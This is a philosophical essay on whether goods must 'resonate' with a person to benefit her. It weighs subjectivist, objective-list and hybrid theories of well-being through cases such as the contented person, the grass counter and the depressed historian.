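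It is not entirely clear whether a good must involve affective engagement by its nature or only in the life of a particular person. Fanciullo says that friendship and play require such engagement but knowledge does not, because a person can know an inane fact that leaves her unmoved or even drives her mad. He therefore rejects any list on which knowledge is good for everyone who has it. But he also offers a test for individuals, on which a thing cannot be good for someone if her having it does not involve affective engagement. This test allows knowledge to be good for an enthusiast, which seems the more sensible result.

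### Weaker connections

Suppose a man has decided that knowledge is essential to a good life for him. He leaves encyclopedias around the house to tempt himself, does an hour of research every night, and chooses friends who like explaining things. One evening, when he has the flu, he reads an entry and learns something, but has no positive attitude towards having learned it. Joe, by contrast, has never had any interest in learning anything.

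This case, Knowledge Lover, comes from a recent defence of the kind of hedonism that treats pleasure as a felt quality. The case is aimed at the usual form of the resonance constraint, which requires a favouring attitude towards each instance of a good. Under that form, the new fact is no better suited to the sick man than it would be to Joe. Alwood's and Fanciullo's versions seem to have the same result if the sick man feels nothing about the fact. Yet he has built his life around learning, and it would be strange to call what he learned that evening alien to him.

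The defence includes three weaker requirements. The mildest requires a person to favour either the particular instance of a good or its kind. The sick man still favours knowledge in general, so the fact he learned can be good for him, while Joe favours neither.

This change does not cover the case of Bee-Keeping. Bea inherited a hive from her parents and looks after it out of obligation. She thinks bee-keeping is pointless and wishes she did not have to do it, but the work always calms her, and she welcomes the calm. Cici is just like her except that the bees only frustrate her. Bea favours neither bee-keeping in general nor any session of it, yet it seems to suit her better than it suits Cici.

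To explain the difference, one can require that the good, or its kind, have a *non-accidental* connection with the person's favouring attitudes. Suppose Cici's partner massages her back while she works. She enjoys the massage, so she too has a favouring attitude while she keeps bees, but this is a coincidence. There are two ways to make the idea more exact:

- On the explanatory definition, the connection is non-accidental if some intrinsic feature of the thing explains, directly or indirectly, why the person has the favouring attitude. Something about bee-keeping itself explains why Bea feels a calm that she welcomes.
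- On the modal definition, it is non-accidental if the thing and the attitude go together in enough of the relevant possible situations. Bea would be calm in most situations where she kept bees, whereas Cici's pleasure depends on having her partner there.

Fanciullo's constraint probably has the same results, since beekeeping involves calm for Bea but does not itself involve a massage for Cici. But "in connection with" is loose, and the idea of a non-accidental connection makes it more definite.

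The remaining version, which owes most to Rosati, requires only that the person *can* care about the good or its kind. She can if she would care about it in enough of the relevant alternative situations where her psychology is still recognisable. On this view, knowledge in itself doesn't benefit someone constitutionally incapable of caring about it. One worry is that almost anyone could come to like classical music without becoming unrecognisable, and we don't want to conclude that it resonates with everybody. A defender can reply that a person with no interest in music, the arts or anything related would have to change a great deal, but no one has yet worked out how much change is too much.

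### What the versions imply for the contented person

Suppose the contented person learned some geometry or finished a difficult project. The table shows whether each version of the requirement allows this to be good for her in itself. Each version states only a necessary condition, so "yes" doesn't mean that it is good for her.

| Requirement | Uninterested even when informed | Uninformed | Altered |
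|---|---|---|---|
| She values the thing itself | No | Not until she values it | No, unless believing it good is enough |
| It fits her, or she is not completely alienated from it | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| She deems it good by her own authority | No | Not until she does so | Depends on whether her earlier verdict still stands |
| She has positive feelings about it | No, if it leaves her cold | Yes, once she enjoys it | No, if it leaves her cold |
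| It attracts her when it benefits her | No | Yes, if she comes to love it | Only if her interest returns |
| It also attracts her when she deliberates | No | Not yet | No |
| Having it involves positive feelings in connection with it | Only if something about it appeals to her | Yes, once something does | Only if something about it still appeals to her |
| She favours it or its kind | No | Not yet | No |
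| It has a non-accidental connection with her favouring attitudes | Probably not | Yes on the modal definition, not yet on the explanatory one | Depends on which attitudes and situations count |
| She can care about it or its kind | Depends on how much she would have to change | Yes | Probably |

Engineered pleasure complicates the cells about feeling. If a drug keeps the woman happy all day, she will be happy while she does geometry. This doesn't show that geometry engages her, because the drug is like Cici's massage and would have made her just as happy if she were watching a wall. But if working through a proof makes her calm in the way that bees make Bea calm, geometry could be good for her on Fanciullo's version, even if she thinks it pointless and would not choose it for its own sake.

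The uninformed woman comes to love geometry in most situations where she learns it, which satisfies the modal definition. The explanatory definition requires that something about geometry explain a favouring attitude of hers, and so far she has none.

The versions disagree most about the altered woman. The procedure need not have changed her beliefs, so she might still sincerely say that her old work was good for her. In that case, she still values the work if valuing is a kind of belief, but not if valuing requires more than belief.

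If the requirement is stated in terms of a person's authority over her own good, the question is which of her judgments counts. She may have judged knowledge good for her years ago and never withdrawn that judgment, even though a procedure has since left her indifferent to it. Her indifference might then be no more relevant than someone's forgetting what he decided. But a person with authority over her own good can presumably change her mind, and it is hard to say whether she has done so when a procedure caused the change.

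It is also hard to tell whether there is a non-accidental connection in her case. Something about her work explained why she loved it, but the explanatory definition does not specify whether past attitudes count. To apply the modal definition, we would need to know whether the relevant situations include ones in which the procedure never took place.

If the requirement is that a person must have the capacity to care about a good, then knowledge could still be good for the altered woman, contrary to Railton's theory. The woman who cared about her work before the procedure is surely recognisable as the same person. The same reasoning might apply to the brilliant mathematician who counts blades of grass, since he would still be recognisable if he loved mathematics for its own sake. A critic could object that this requirement is too weak, because almost anyone clever enough to do mathematics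 might count as able to care about it.

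## The argument against objective goods and its disputed premises

Whichever version of the resonance constraint we choose, it counts against objective-list and perfectionist theories only together with two further claims. The full argument is:

1. Nothing is intrinsically good for a person unless it resonates with that person.
2. Objective-list and perfectionist theories imply that knowledge and achievement are intrinsically good for everyone.
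3. Knowledge and achievement do not resonate with some people, even when those people are well informed.
4. So objective-list and perfectionist theories are false of those people.

Alwood quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley on the underlying worry: "how could something be good for me if I didn't care about it?"

Fanciullo points out that a single quirky person who is indifferent to something could refute the claim that it is good for everyone. But we couldn't infer from this that it isn't good for others. Knowledge could still be good for the people it engages, and for reasons other than their interest in it. Their interest might be like knowing the language a joke is told in, which is necessary for getting the joke but isn't what makes it funny. A list theorist could therefore accept the argument and say that knowledge is good for everyone who can care about it. Perfectionists would find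 this harder, because they hold that reasoning is good for people because it is a characteristic human capacity, and people who find reasoning dull are as human as anyone else.

"Resonate" must also mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3. If a thing resonates with a person only when she already values it, premise 3 is plainly true, since many people value neither physics nor difficult projects, but premise 1 is hard to accept. If a thing resonates with her as long as she could come to care about it, premise 1 is much easier to accept, but premise 3 is true only if some people could never come to care about such things, which is hard to establish.

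Some theories avoid premise 2 by making enjoyment or love part of the goods. Traditional theories do not, so the dispute about them is over premises 1 and 3.

### Reasons for the first premise

In *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, Dorsey (2017) admits that the first premise has surprisingly little support, although virtually everyone finds it plausible. He tries to support it with his "relationship to value" argument, which rests partly on what it means to be a valuer and on the peculiar relationship that valuers have to the things they value. In other work, which Alwood quotes, he writes that people should be "sovereign" over their own good and have the authority to determine it.

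One way to develop this idea is to compare a person with a plant. A plant can do well or badly but has no view about what counts as doing well, whereas a person who can value things does have a view and decides what is worth having in her life. If what she values made no difference to what is good for her, her good would be no more up to her than a plant's good is up to the plant.

An objectivist can agree that valuers have a special relationship to their own good without agreeing that they have authority over it. People who can see have a special relationship to colours, but they don't have authority over what colour things are. Valuing might similarly be an ability to recognise what is good, which people can exercise well or badly. Authority seems the better description when someone prefers gardening to chess, because it is hard to say what she would be failing to recognise. It seems less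 apt when a man decides that his friendships are worthless. So what valuers are like may support some authority over one's own good without supporting a veto over everything on the list of objective goods.

Critics also suspect that the first premise only restates subjectivism. Alwood makes this complaint about the version that requires a person's say-so, and *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) extends it to every version. Some philosophers have called the thought that a person's good must fit her the "beating heart" of subjectivism. The paper's "No-Beating-Heart Challenge" holds that a statement of this thought can support subjectivism only if it is distinct, exclusive and explicit, and that no statement is all three. Roughly, the statement must differ from subjectivism itself, must not be equally available to objectivists, and must not rest on metaphor.

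Each version of the premise discussed so far has a problem. "Her good must be suited to her" is a metaphor. "Only what she favours is good for her" almost states subjectivism itself. "Her good must involve some positive feeling" is clear and distinct from subjectivism, but a hedonist who is not a subjectivist can accept it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to argue from resonance to subjectivism, but the argument against objective goods needs only a requirement that knowledge sometimes fails to meet. It doesn't matter if hedonists can accept that requirement too. Fanciullo's constraint is such a requirement, and we can accept it without accepting that people's attitudes are what make things good for them.

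The premise still needs support that does not presuppose it. Fanciullo relies on the example of Ann, who is unmoved by her job, family and religion. But an objectivist can deny that any of these benefits her without appealing to her feelings, because a manipulative family doesn't provide loving relationships and pointless work isn't a significant achievement. A better test would be someone who actually has the goods on the list but isn't engaged by any of them.

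### When nothing engages a person

Suppose a historian becomes severely depressed. She has loyal friends, a good marriage, a respected book and a deep knowledge of her period, but she now gets no pleasure from these things and doesn't want them.

On a theory like Hooker's, her friendships, her book and her knowledge still add something to her life. The theory doesn't have to imply that she is doing well, because pleasure is also on his list and she has none. But if enough of the other goods could make up for the missing pleasure, she might have a very good life while feeling nothing about it. Fletcher, as Alwood quotes him, counts a theory as non-alienating only if it rules this out. A list theorist could rule it out by holding that nobody can have a high level of well-being without some enjoyment. On that view, her friendships could still be good for her now.

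Telling the historian that her friendships are good for her now is not obviously intolerable. Her friends may well say so, and when she recovers she may agree with them. But they could mean that the friendships *will* be good for her again. Jennifer Hawkins distinguishes goods that already add value to a life from merely possible goods, and a supporter of the first premise can apply the requirement only to goods that already add value. On this view, the historian's friendships add nothing to her life at present, but they would if she recovered, and this is one reason to treat her.

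Railton's theory has more trouble with the case. Information doesn't cure depression, so her informed self may want nothing for her either. Railton's remark requires a person to be "rational and aware", and we might say that a depressed person is not, but she may reason well and have accurate beliefs. Calling her irrational because friendship doesn't move her comes close to assuming that friendship is good for her, which is what objectivists believe. Appealing to what she cared about before she became ill would be safer, though Railton's theory would then have to give past concerns weight that it doesn't otherwise give them.

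If we appeal to merely possible goods for the historian, we should do the same for the altered woman, who lost her interest in knowledge through the procedure that made her content. A treatment that restored the interest would make knowledge available to her as a good, just as recovery makes friendship available to the historian. Unlike the woman's condition, depression usually hurts, which is an excellent reason to treat it but has nothing to do with friendship or knowledge. To set that reason aside, we can imagine a depression that left the historian flat but free of pain. Many people would still think it bad for her, which suggests that they care about more than her suffering.

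Depression also poses a problem for subjectivists who want to say *how* well someone's life is going. *Can Subjectivism Account for Degrees of Wellbeing?* (2021) considers two models. The relative model measures the proportion of what a person favours that she has, while the absolute model measures the total amount she has of what she favours. Suppose the historian's only remaining desire is to lie in a dark room, and she is lying in one. The relative model then seems to imply that she is doing very well, and the paper rejects it because it can't explain why some kinds of depression are bad for people.

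The absolute model can explain this, since she now has far fewer satisfied desires than before. But it also seems to imply that someone who wants little and has all of it would be better off if she had more desires and they were satisfied, even if she sees no point in acquiring them. The paper argues that this model violates the resonance constraint. It also conflicts with what the paper calls the Epicurean intuition, roughly that a person can live well by wanting little. If this is right, subjectivists can account for the harm of depression only by giving up the idea that made their view attractive. A hedonist can explain the harm more simply, since depression takes away pleasure. But this explanation doesn't support the view that the contented person is missing anything, since she has plenty of pleasure.

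### Two outright denials

Some objectivists deny the first premise. Finnis held that taking part in a basic good such as knowledge is worthwhile even when it is emotionally dry. On this view, the historian still gains something if she keeps working in the archive without pleasure.

But "worthwhile" can mean several things. We might think that her book is important, that she has a duty to finish it, or that her persistence is admirable, without thinking that the work makes her life better for her. Only this last claim contradicts the first premise. It is hard to tell whether we sympathize with Finnis because of this claim or the others, especially since the example is about someone who persists in difficult circumstances.

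The philosopher Richard Arneson offers a case in which the benefit is clearly to the person herself. As Reichlin describes it, Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her in return, but she has no positive attitude towards this part of her life. Arneson concludes that something can benefit a person even if she has no positive attitude towards it. Reichlin replies that the case is impossible, because Samantha can't deeply love the other person without somehow endorsing the relationship.

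This reply seems too quick. A woman can love someone and wish that she didn't, perhaps because she thinks love makes people weak. Reichlin observes elsewhere in the paper that wanting a friend to be happy doesn't imply any desire for friendship. Similarly, Samantha loves a person, and her love need not include an attitude towards being in love.

Even so, Samantha's case doesn't refute every version of the premise. It counts against Dorsey's, on which she must value the love itself. But she presumably feels warmth and delight when she is with the person she loves, and that is enough for Fanciullo's. If we remove those feelings too, Reichlin's objection becomes much stronger, because little remains that we would call love. Knowledge differs from love because someone can understand a proof perfectly and feel nothing about it, so Arneson's example does little to help an objectivist show that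 the proof would benefit her.

### Mistaken judges and those who cannot judge

Alwood's John, the religious man who believes that only closeness to God benefits him, is another counterexample to some versions of the first premise. One might object that John lacks the concept of well-being. Alwood replies that philosophers who disagree about well-being don't accuse each other of lacking the concept.

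Alwood tries to strengthen the case by adding that John's emotions might turn out to be as detached from his real interests as his judgements are, but this may weaken it. If John enjoys what he gets and only denies that it benefits him, he plausibly does benefit, but what he gets also engages him in the way Railton required. If he feels nothing when his desires are satisfied, he is more like the man who turns on radios for no reason, and it is no longer clear that he benefits. Neither version describes someone who clearly benefits from something that does not engage him at all.

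John's mistakes matter for how we treat reports. The contented person could be wrong when she says that she isn't missing anything, just as John is wrong when he says that a satisfied desire "does nothing for me".

Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments against Judgment Subjectivism*, raises a related objection to Dorsey's account of valuing. On that account, a person values something to the extent that she would believe, under the proper conditions, that it is good for her in itself. A welfare nihilist, who believes that nothing is good for her, might hold this view for philosophical reasons while enjoying an excellent dinner with friends. If she would still hold it under the proper conditions, then on Dorsey's version of subjectivism the evening does her no good. We can't assume that the proper conditions would correct her, because more information about the dinner wouldn't change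 such a general conviction, and we can't call the conviction false without relying on some fact about her good that doesn't depend on what she believes.

Infants and many animals can't form such beliefs, which is why some philosophers think adults and infants need different theories of well-being. Fanciullo cites Donald Bruckner and Benjamin Yelle as examples. On this approach, valuing could be necessary for an adult's good but not for a baby's.

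Lin argues in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare* that this does not solve the problem. He calls a theory sophisticated if something can be good for a person only when she relates to it in a way that requires a fair amount of cognitive or psychological sophistication, such as believing that it is good. Simple theories, like hedonism, require only basic capacities. A list theory that includes pleasure also counts as simple, even if other items are beyond an infant, because pleasure alone can give the infant some well-being.

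Lin grants for the sake of argument that different theories might be true of different individuals. He then imagines Baby, who will grow into a typical adult. Suppose hedonism is true of Baby now, and he is very well off because he has a great deal of pleasure and hardly any pain. These amounts stay the same as he grows up. At some point he acquires the capacity to value things, and from then on a sophisticated theory is supposed to be true of him. But suppose that for a while he values nothing. On the sophisticated theory, nothing is good for him during this period, so his well-being has fallen from very high to zero at best. It is implausible that merely acquiring a capacity could make him so much worse off. Lin concludes that no sophisticated theory is true of adults either. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), he uses newborns to make what he calls a presumptive case against nearly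 every existing version of subjectivism.

A draft paper, *In defence of welfare subjectivism*, proposes a theory in two parts and defends it against Lin. The first part says that a person's welfare depends on her judgements about what is good or bad for her, if she is capable of making them. The second says that otherwise it depends on her desires. This covers infants, but Baby comes under the first part as soon as he is capable of such judgements, before he has made any. A defender could say that the capacity develops gradually and that nobody acquires it without beginning to use it. That is probably true of real children, but it would be odd if the theory depended on it. Alternatively, the second part could apply whenever someone makes no judgements, even if he could. But then an adult who enjoys things without judging them good would also benefit from them, and valuing would no longer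 be necessary for an adult's good.

Lin's argument seems convincing against versions that require a person to value what is good for her. It is much weaker against Railton's original remark, because food, warmth and faces attract infants, and Fanciullo counts this attraction as engagement. This difference doesn't change the contented person's case if learning has no appeal for her, because then it doesn't engage her even in this undemanding sense.

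### Would anyone who understood be attracted?

An objectivist can also grant the first premise and deny the third. If knowledge and achievement would attract anyone who properly understood them, then they resonate with everyone in the sense Railton required, and the argument applies to no one.

Reichlin's view that objective goods are desirable comes close to this. He takes the idea from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who distinguished what people desire from what they should desire. Reichlin predicts that someone who doesn't want friendship will in all likelihood come to favour it once she has experienced it. Her good therefore has a stable connection with her attitudes, even though her attitudes don't make it good.

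Much of his evidence comes from common experience, such as that of shy people who are glad someone talked them into making friends. He also mentions the anguish of older people who realise they are losing their cognitive capacities, and cites research on the value of personal projects in later life. These examples support the claim that people often underestimate how much they would enjoy something unfamiliar, but they are weaker evidence that nearly everyone would enjoy it. We hear more from people who took up a project and loved it than from those who tried one and gave up. And when people persuade a friend to try something, they have often chosen a friend they already expected to like it.

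Better evidence would come from following people who initially had no interest in learning, giving some of them a real opportunity to learn, and seeing how many were still indifferent years later. We would also need to know what they had come to like. A man who joins an evening class in astronomy may keep going because he enjoys the company, in which case we learn something about friendship but very little about knowledge. And we couldn't exclude the people who remained indifferent as unreasonable without other evidence that they were. Reichlin's claim is about "most reasonable people", so if indifference to knowledge were itself enough to make someone unreasonable, no result could count against the claim.

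Reichlin accepts that some people may still feel alienated even with excellent evidence of this sort, but he thinks a good is no less good because a reasonable person doesn't accept it. For those people, he denies the first premise instead of disputing the third. He also allows that autonomy may be less valuable for people who find decisions difficult, though he insists that it still has some value for them. If a person's psychology can make autonomy less good for her, we need some reason why it could never remove the benefit entirely.

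Near-universal attraction also wouldn't settle the dispute between objectivists and subjectivists, since both expect most people to want friendship. They disagree about the few who don't want it even after trying it. So the reply works well for the uninformed contented person, who would love geometry if she learned some. But if the contented person would stay uninterested however much she knew, the objectivist has to reject the first premise.

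### The man who counts grass

Rawls's example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass helps compare the drawbacks of accepting and rejecting that premise. The man is happy and knows what else he could be doing. Reichlin allows that collecting stamps may be an achievement that benefits someone, but he does not think counting grass is one.

It is not quite obvious that the man who counts blades of grass is indifferent to knowledge and achievement. If he minds losing count, he cares about getting the right number and finishing the job. An objectivist might say that he already values knowledge and achievement and has merely chosen poor examples of them. But someone can care how many blades of grass there are without any interest in physics, and it would be a stretch to say that physics resonates with him because he cares about the count. To keep the case simple, suppose that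 he likes counting and doesn't mind mistakes.

If we keep the first premise, we have to say that learning physics would not in itself benefit him. Many people will find this hard to believe, and will think of how they would feel if he were their son. But we can keep the premise and still say that some lives are better than his. Compare him with an equally happy woman who spends her days on mathematics that she loves. Since resonance is only a necessary condition, we can say that mathematical knowledge makes her life better than his, and that it can do this because it engages her. He would still gain nothing from learning the same theorems. Similarly, someone with no ear for music gains nothing from tonight's concert, but may still be unlucky to lack one. Parents can reasonably hope that their child will have wide interests, because more things can then benefit the child.

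Subjectivists can't easily say this. If the man favours his counting as strongly as the woman favours her mathematics, and both get what they favour, many subjectivists will have to treat the two lives as equally good. That implication counts against subjectivism, and the argument against objective goods doesn't require us to accept it.

If we reject the first premise, we can say directly that the man is missing something. Suppose he has a twin who is just as happy counting grass but also understands a good deal of physics, which bores him. We would have to say that the twin is better off. How much better depends on how much weight we give to knowledge that doesn't interest the person who has it. If we give it very little, the twin's advantage is easy to accept but too small to explain why the grass counter's life seems so impoverished to people. If we give it a lot, we can explain that reaction,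 but the depressed historian may be doing rather well, and it could be better for the grass counter to give up much of his happiness for knowledge he will never care about.

The premise therefore seems easier to keep in this case. It is harder to keep in the case of the altered woman, who once loved her work. We can still say that her life is worse than the one she would have had without the procedure, because in that life knowledge would have engaged and benefited her. This partly explains why Nagel's contented infant strikes people as the victim of a misfortune. But if she now remains unmoved however much she learns, the premise implies that learning would do her no good in itself, and anyone who thinks it would has a reason to reject the premise.

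## Objective theories that require enjoyment or love of the good

The argument against objective goods depends on the claim that someone can have a good and be unmoved by it. Some philosophers try to rule this out by making favouring attitudes part of the goods themselves, or necessary for benefiting from them.

Theories that require enjoyment or love of the good are meant to improve on unconditional lists like the one in Rice's *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013). On such a list, an achievement can benefit someone who takes no pleasure in it. Hooker agrees, and argues against the view that people must combine the goods on his list to benefit.

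We can see what difference the newer theories make by comparing the contented person with someone whose life is nearly the reverse. A doctor spends twenty years ridding a poor region of a disease because she believes that somebody ought to. She succeeds, and comes to understand the disease better than anyone else. But unlike the depressed historian, who used to enjoy her work, the doctor has never enjoyed hers. She feels no joy at her success, and nothing else in her life satisfies her either. She has no close friends, but she isn't in pain.

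### Fletcher's list

Fletcher's own list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He agrees with Railton that some lists are intolerable. If the only things good for people were living in a certain kind of community, filling a certain social role or doing a certain kind of work, someone could be very well off while loathing everything about her life. But Fletcher argues that every item on his list has favouring attitudes as a necessary component, so nobody can have these goods without being engaged in some way.

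Like hedonism in the case of the ascetic, Fletcher's theory doesn't require a person to favour a good in order to benefit from it. He claims that whether she *has* the good depends on her favouring attitudes. Someone who stopped caring about her friend, for example, would no longer have the friendship. He thinks this is enough to capture what people find compelling in Railton's remark.

He also thinks it avoids a fault in the desire theory, on which wanting something is enough to make it good for you. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, gives an example from Richard Kraut of a man who hires a crew and a fleet of trucks to knock down as many icicles as possible before they melt. If he gets no pleasure from this, it is hard to believe that each icicle he knocks down makes his life better. On Fletcher's theory, the man's desire matters only if it is part of something on the list.

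Woodard is not sure that Fletcher has answered the alienation objection, because a person can be happy without valuing happiness. Reichlin makes a similar complaint about friendship. However, Railton did not require people to value these goods. A man who enjoys his friendships without valuing them already has the connection Railton wanted.

A more serious question is whether every item on the list includes a favouring attitude, and of what kind. Friendship clearly does, and happiness probably does too, since it is hard to imagine a happy person who likes nothing about her life. Pleasure does if it consists in liking or wanting a sensation, but if it is simply a felt quality, a person might feel it and be indifferent to it. Fletcher accepts that his theory depends on the correct account of each good, so he can't assume that pleasure includes a favouring attitude.

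Self-respect involves valuing oneself, but it may bring no pleasure. A prisoner can keep his self-respect by refusing to beg, and feel only cold and hunger. Virtue also involves caring about things, though a brave person may hate every minute of what she is doing. It is also doubtful that virtue belongs on a list of what benefits the virtuous person. Hooker leaves it off his list, and Reichlin thinks that virtue too often fails to bring happiness. Korva seems to be an example, since she would be worse off if she gave up meat.

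Fletcher argues in a footnote that to achieve something is to succeed in one's aim, and that aiming at something is a desire or at least resembles one. This seems right, since a man who discovers a useful chemical by knocking over a jar hasn't achieved much. But the doctor had an aim for twenty years and never enjoyed pursuing it. The man who turns on every radio he sees also has an aim. So achievement requires an aim but not enjoyment. If something can be good for a person only when having it involves positive feeling, as Fanciullo holds, the doctor's achievement is not good for her.

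Most people who work at something for twenty years probably find the goal at least somewhat appealing, which would make the doctor a rare case. But some people finish long projects out of duty, fear or habit, and an aim they have for these reasons connects them only weakly to their success.

### Why knowledge is not on the list

Fletcher leaves out knowledge, which causes objectivists the most trouble because someone can know a fact without having wanted to know it or being glad to know it. His reason is that including it would count the same benefit twice. When knowledge seems good for a person, he suggests, she really benefits from achieving her aim of finding something out, or from exercising an intellectual virtue.

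This explanation works well for the amateur sleuth, who would have achieved something by solving her case, but less well for knowledge that nobody was looking for. Suppose a woman who has never wondered about her parentage gets a letter from a stranger explaining who her biological parents were. She made no effort to find out, and reading a letter takes little intellectual virtue, so if the news neither pleases nor helps her, she gains nothing on Fletcher's list. Some people will still think she is better off knowing, and Hooker, who ranks important knowledge about oneself highly, would presumably agree.

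People who doubt that unwelcome facts can benefit anyone will see this as an advantage. But it means Fletcher avoids the alienation objection partly by giving up the good it most clearly applies to. Objectivists can't use his reply if they think the contented person is missing something because she knows so little.

It is also unclear how well the doctor is doing on Fletcher's theory, because Fletcher doesn't say how much each good counts. He allows that some amount of any one good might be enough for a good life, in which case the doctor could live well on achievement alone. He also allows that some goods might be necessary, and if happiness were one of them, achievement alone would not be enough. He leaves open whether the goods benefit people unconditionally, so he could add that achievements benefit only people who find them satisfying. But then his theory would be close to one on which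 people benefit by enjoying what is good.

### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

That idea goes back to Parfit. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he wrote that some people become hedonists because they think knowledge or awareness of beauty would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They conclude that enjoyment must be what is good. Parfit pointed out that this conclusion assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. Knowledge might be worth nothing to a person by itself, yet enjoying knowledge might still be much better for her than enjoying something trivial. He suggested, without endorsing the view, that pleasure and objective goods might benefit people only in combination.

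Kagan (2009) develops this suggestion in *Well-being as enjoying the good*. Woodard quotes him as saying that a person is well off if and only if there are objective goods in her life and she takes pleasure in them. Philosophers usually call this a hybrid theory, because what benefits her depends on both her attitudes and objective value.

A person has to take pleasure in the good thing itself. A man who enjoys a concert because his seat is comfortable is not enjoying the music. It is harder to say when the enjoyment must occur. Robert Adams, who holds a similar view, imagines someone who swims the English Channel. Her hours in the water are mostly cold, tiring and anxious, but she savours the achievement afterwards, and Adams thinks we can count the swim as something she enjoys. Woodard finds this plausible, but notes that we might be less comfortable saying so if the enjoyment came years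 or decades later.

Other theories of this kind require that a person pursue something worthwhile, not that she enjoy it. On Joseph Raz's version, a person's well-being consists mainly in succeeding at worthwhile goals. The doctor succeeded at such a goal, so she benefits on Raz's theory but not on Kagan's. A theory can therefore require both an attitude and an objective good without ensuring that a person finds her good at all satisfying. Only Kagan's and Adams's versions clearly ensure that she does.

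Kagan's theory meets nearly every version of the requirement that a person's good engage her, because it holds that only things she enjoys can benefit her. The historian therefore gains nothing from her book while she doesn't enjoy it, and the grass counter's twin gains nothing from physics that bores him.

Suppose a contented person gets much of her pleasure from things of no objective worth, such as counting grains of sand. On Kagan's theory, that pleasure does nothing for her, however intense it is. Railton's requirement doesn't rule this out, since it is only a necessary condition. But it is odd to be so concerned that people might not enjoy what is good for them, and then deny that much of a contented person's enjoyment benefits her.

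Hooker uses a more everyday example against Raz. Ajay pursues worthwhile goals with some success. Then someone introduces him to a drink that he savours each night before bed, or he starts having particularly pleasant dreams. His well-being seems to have increased a little, even though he has achieved nothing more.

Defenders have several replies. Adams suggests that people who enjoy physical pleasure are normally enjoying healthy life, which he thinks is excellent. Kagan suggests that all sensory pleasure might be enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. This could explain Ajay's pleasure in his drink, but not the pleasure someone takes in counting sand, which is not a bodily sensation. It also looks like a way of finding a worthy object for every pleasure, and if every pleasure has one, the requirement no longer excludes any.

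Defenders of these theories could deny that worthless pleasures benefit people. Woodard thinks they are no worse off than hedonists if they reject the intuition that unenjoyed achievements are beneficial, since hedonists reject it too. That is fair, but hedonists don't have to deny that Ajay benefits from his drink. It is much easier to believe that the doctor gets nothing from her success than that Ajay gets nothing from his dreams.

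### How enjoyment and worth might combine

Woodard thinks that hybrid theorists can avoid some of these problems by dropping the claim that both elements are necessary. On his account, the contribution of each need only depend on the other. To illustrate what this allows, let *E* stand for how much a person enjoys something and *G* for how good the thing is.

- If both are necessary, the benefit might be *E* × *G*, which is zero whenever either is zero.
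- If each counts by itself and counts for more in the presence of the other, it might be *E* + *G* + (*E* × *G*). Someone with 3 of one and none of the other gets 3, while someone with 3 of each gets 15.
- If enjoyment always counts and worth only increases its value, it might be *E* + (*E* × *G*).

The second formula is close to an example Woodard gives. It allows for Ajay's drink, but it also implies that the doctor benefits from success she doesn't enjoy, so the alienation objection applies again. The third formula also allows for the drink, but it avoids the objection because under it nothing benefits a person unless she enjoys it.

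The choice matters in a case from Heathwood, which Woodard discusses. We want to reward a friend with a concert. She would be ecstatic to hear Madonna and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, but suppose Davis's music is much more worthy of enjoyment. If her enjoyment would be 9 for Madonna and 2 for Davis, and the music is worth 2 and 10 respectively, multiplying gives Madonna 18 and Davis 20, so we should send her to hear Davis. Heathwood thinks this is wrong and isn't how people think about benefiting their friends. The third formula gives Madonna 27 and Davis 22, but a large enough difference in worth would reverse this result. Anyone who thinks the friend should always get the evening she would enjoy more therefore has to give worth very little weight, or none.

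### Attitudes that create value

Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, classify these theories differently. They hold that a theory has a subjective element only if it allows people's attitudes to make things good for them when nothing about those things calls for the attitude. They call this the "Revised Euthyphronic View", after Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it.

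An attitude is *warranted* if it is a fitting response to something objectively good, like admiration for a friend's courage. It is *warrantless* if its object has no objective value or disvalue, as when someone prefers the taste of one whisky to another. On Kagan's theory, only warranted enjoyment benefits anyone, so by this standard the theory is entirely objective. By Heathwood's definitions, however, it is neither objective, because every good involves a favouring attitude, nor subjective, because some things people enjoy do them no good.

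It matters whether Kagan's theory is objective, because if it is, objectivists can give enjoyment a large role without conceding anything to subjectivists. They can say that loving a good thing adds to the benefit of having it. They can even say that objective goods are worth little to someone who doesn't love them, so nobody can be very well off without enjoying her life.

Wall and Sobel support this bonus for warranted love by appealing to what someone who cares about a friend would want for her. Other things being equal, he would want her to love something worthwhile rather than something worthless. This is plausible, though he, like a parent, may be thinking partly of what is admirable.

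Even with this bonus, Wall and Sobel think an objective theory is incomplete. Two people might have the same objective goods and enjoy them equally, while one of them also gets a great deal of pleasure from tastes, colours and sounds that have no objective worth. She seems better off, and the best explanation is that her liking these things makes them good for her.

Parfit accepted something like this for sensations. He thought that liking a sensation can give someone a reason to seek it even if she had no reason to like it, but he denied that desires for other things can do the same. Wall and Sobel see no good reason to limit the claim to sensations. If liking a taste can make it good for you, then wanting something else with no objective worth should be able to make that thing good for you too, provided that you have an accurate idea of it and it isn't objectively bad. On this view, the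 grass counter benefits from his counting, even if only a little.

An objectivist might reply, following Fletcher's treatment of pleasure, that the valuable thing combines a sensation with a liking for it. This combination could be an objective good because it is good without any further attitude towards it. Wall and Sobel answer with a comparison to doubles tennis. If Roger Federer wins with any partner, and his partner can win only with him, they are not equally responsible for winning. Similarly, when a favouring attitude would make almost any object good for someone, we should attribute the value to the attitude.

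Their robust hybrid theory therefore includes both objective goods, which can benefit people without engaging them, and warrantless attitudes, which can make things good even when those things have no objective value. They call it robust because neither element is a minor addition to the other.

*Hybrid Goods* (Wall and Sobel 2025) also discusses single goods that contain both kinds of value, including friendship. A friendship can be worthwhile because two people are kind and loyal to each other, but either of them might have met many equally kind and loyal people without taking to them. Part of what makes this friendship good for each of them may be that they simply like the other person.

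### Resonance without a veto

On the robust hybrid theory, some goods benefit a person who doesn't care about them, so the theory conflicts with most versions of the resonance constraint. Wall and Sobel give the example of a violinist who sharpens her ear, develops her talent and achieves a good deal, but doesn't enjoy playing or think it a good use of her time. They think she plausibly still benefits. Her talent and achievements are part of *her* good, and not just good in general, because they are hers.

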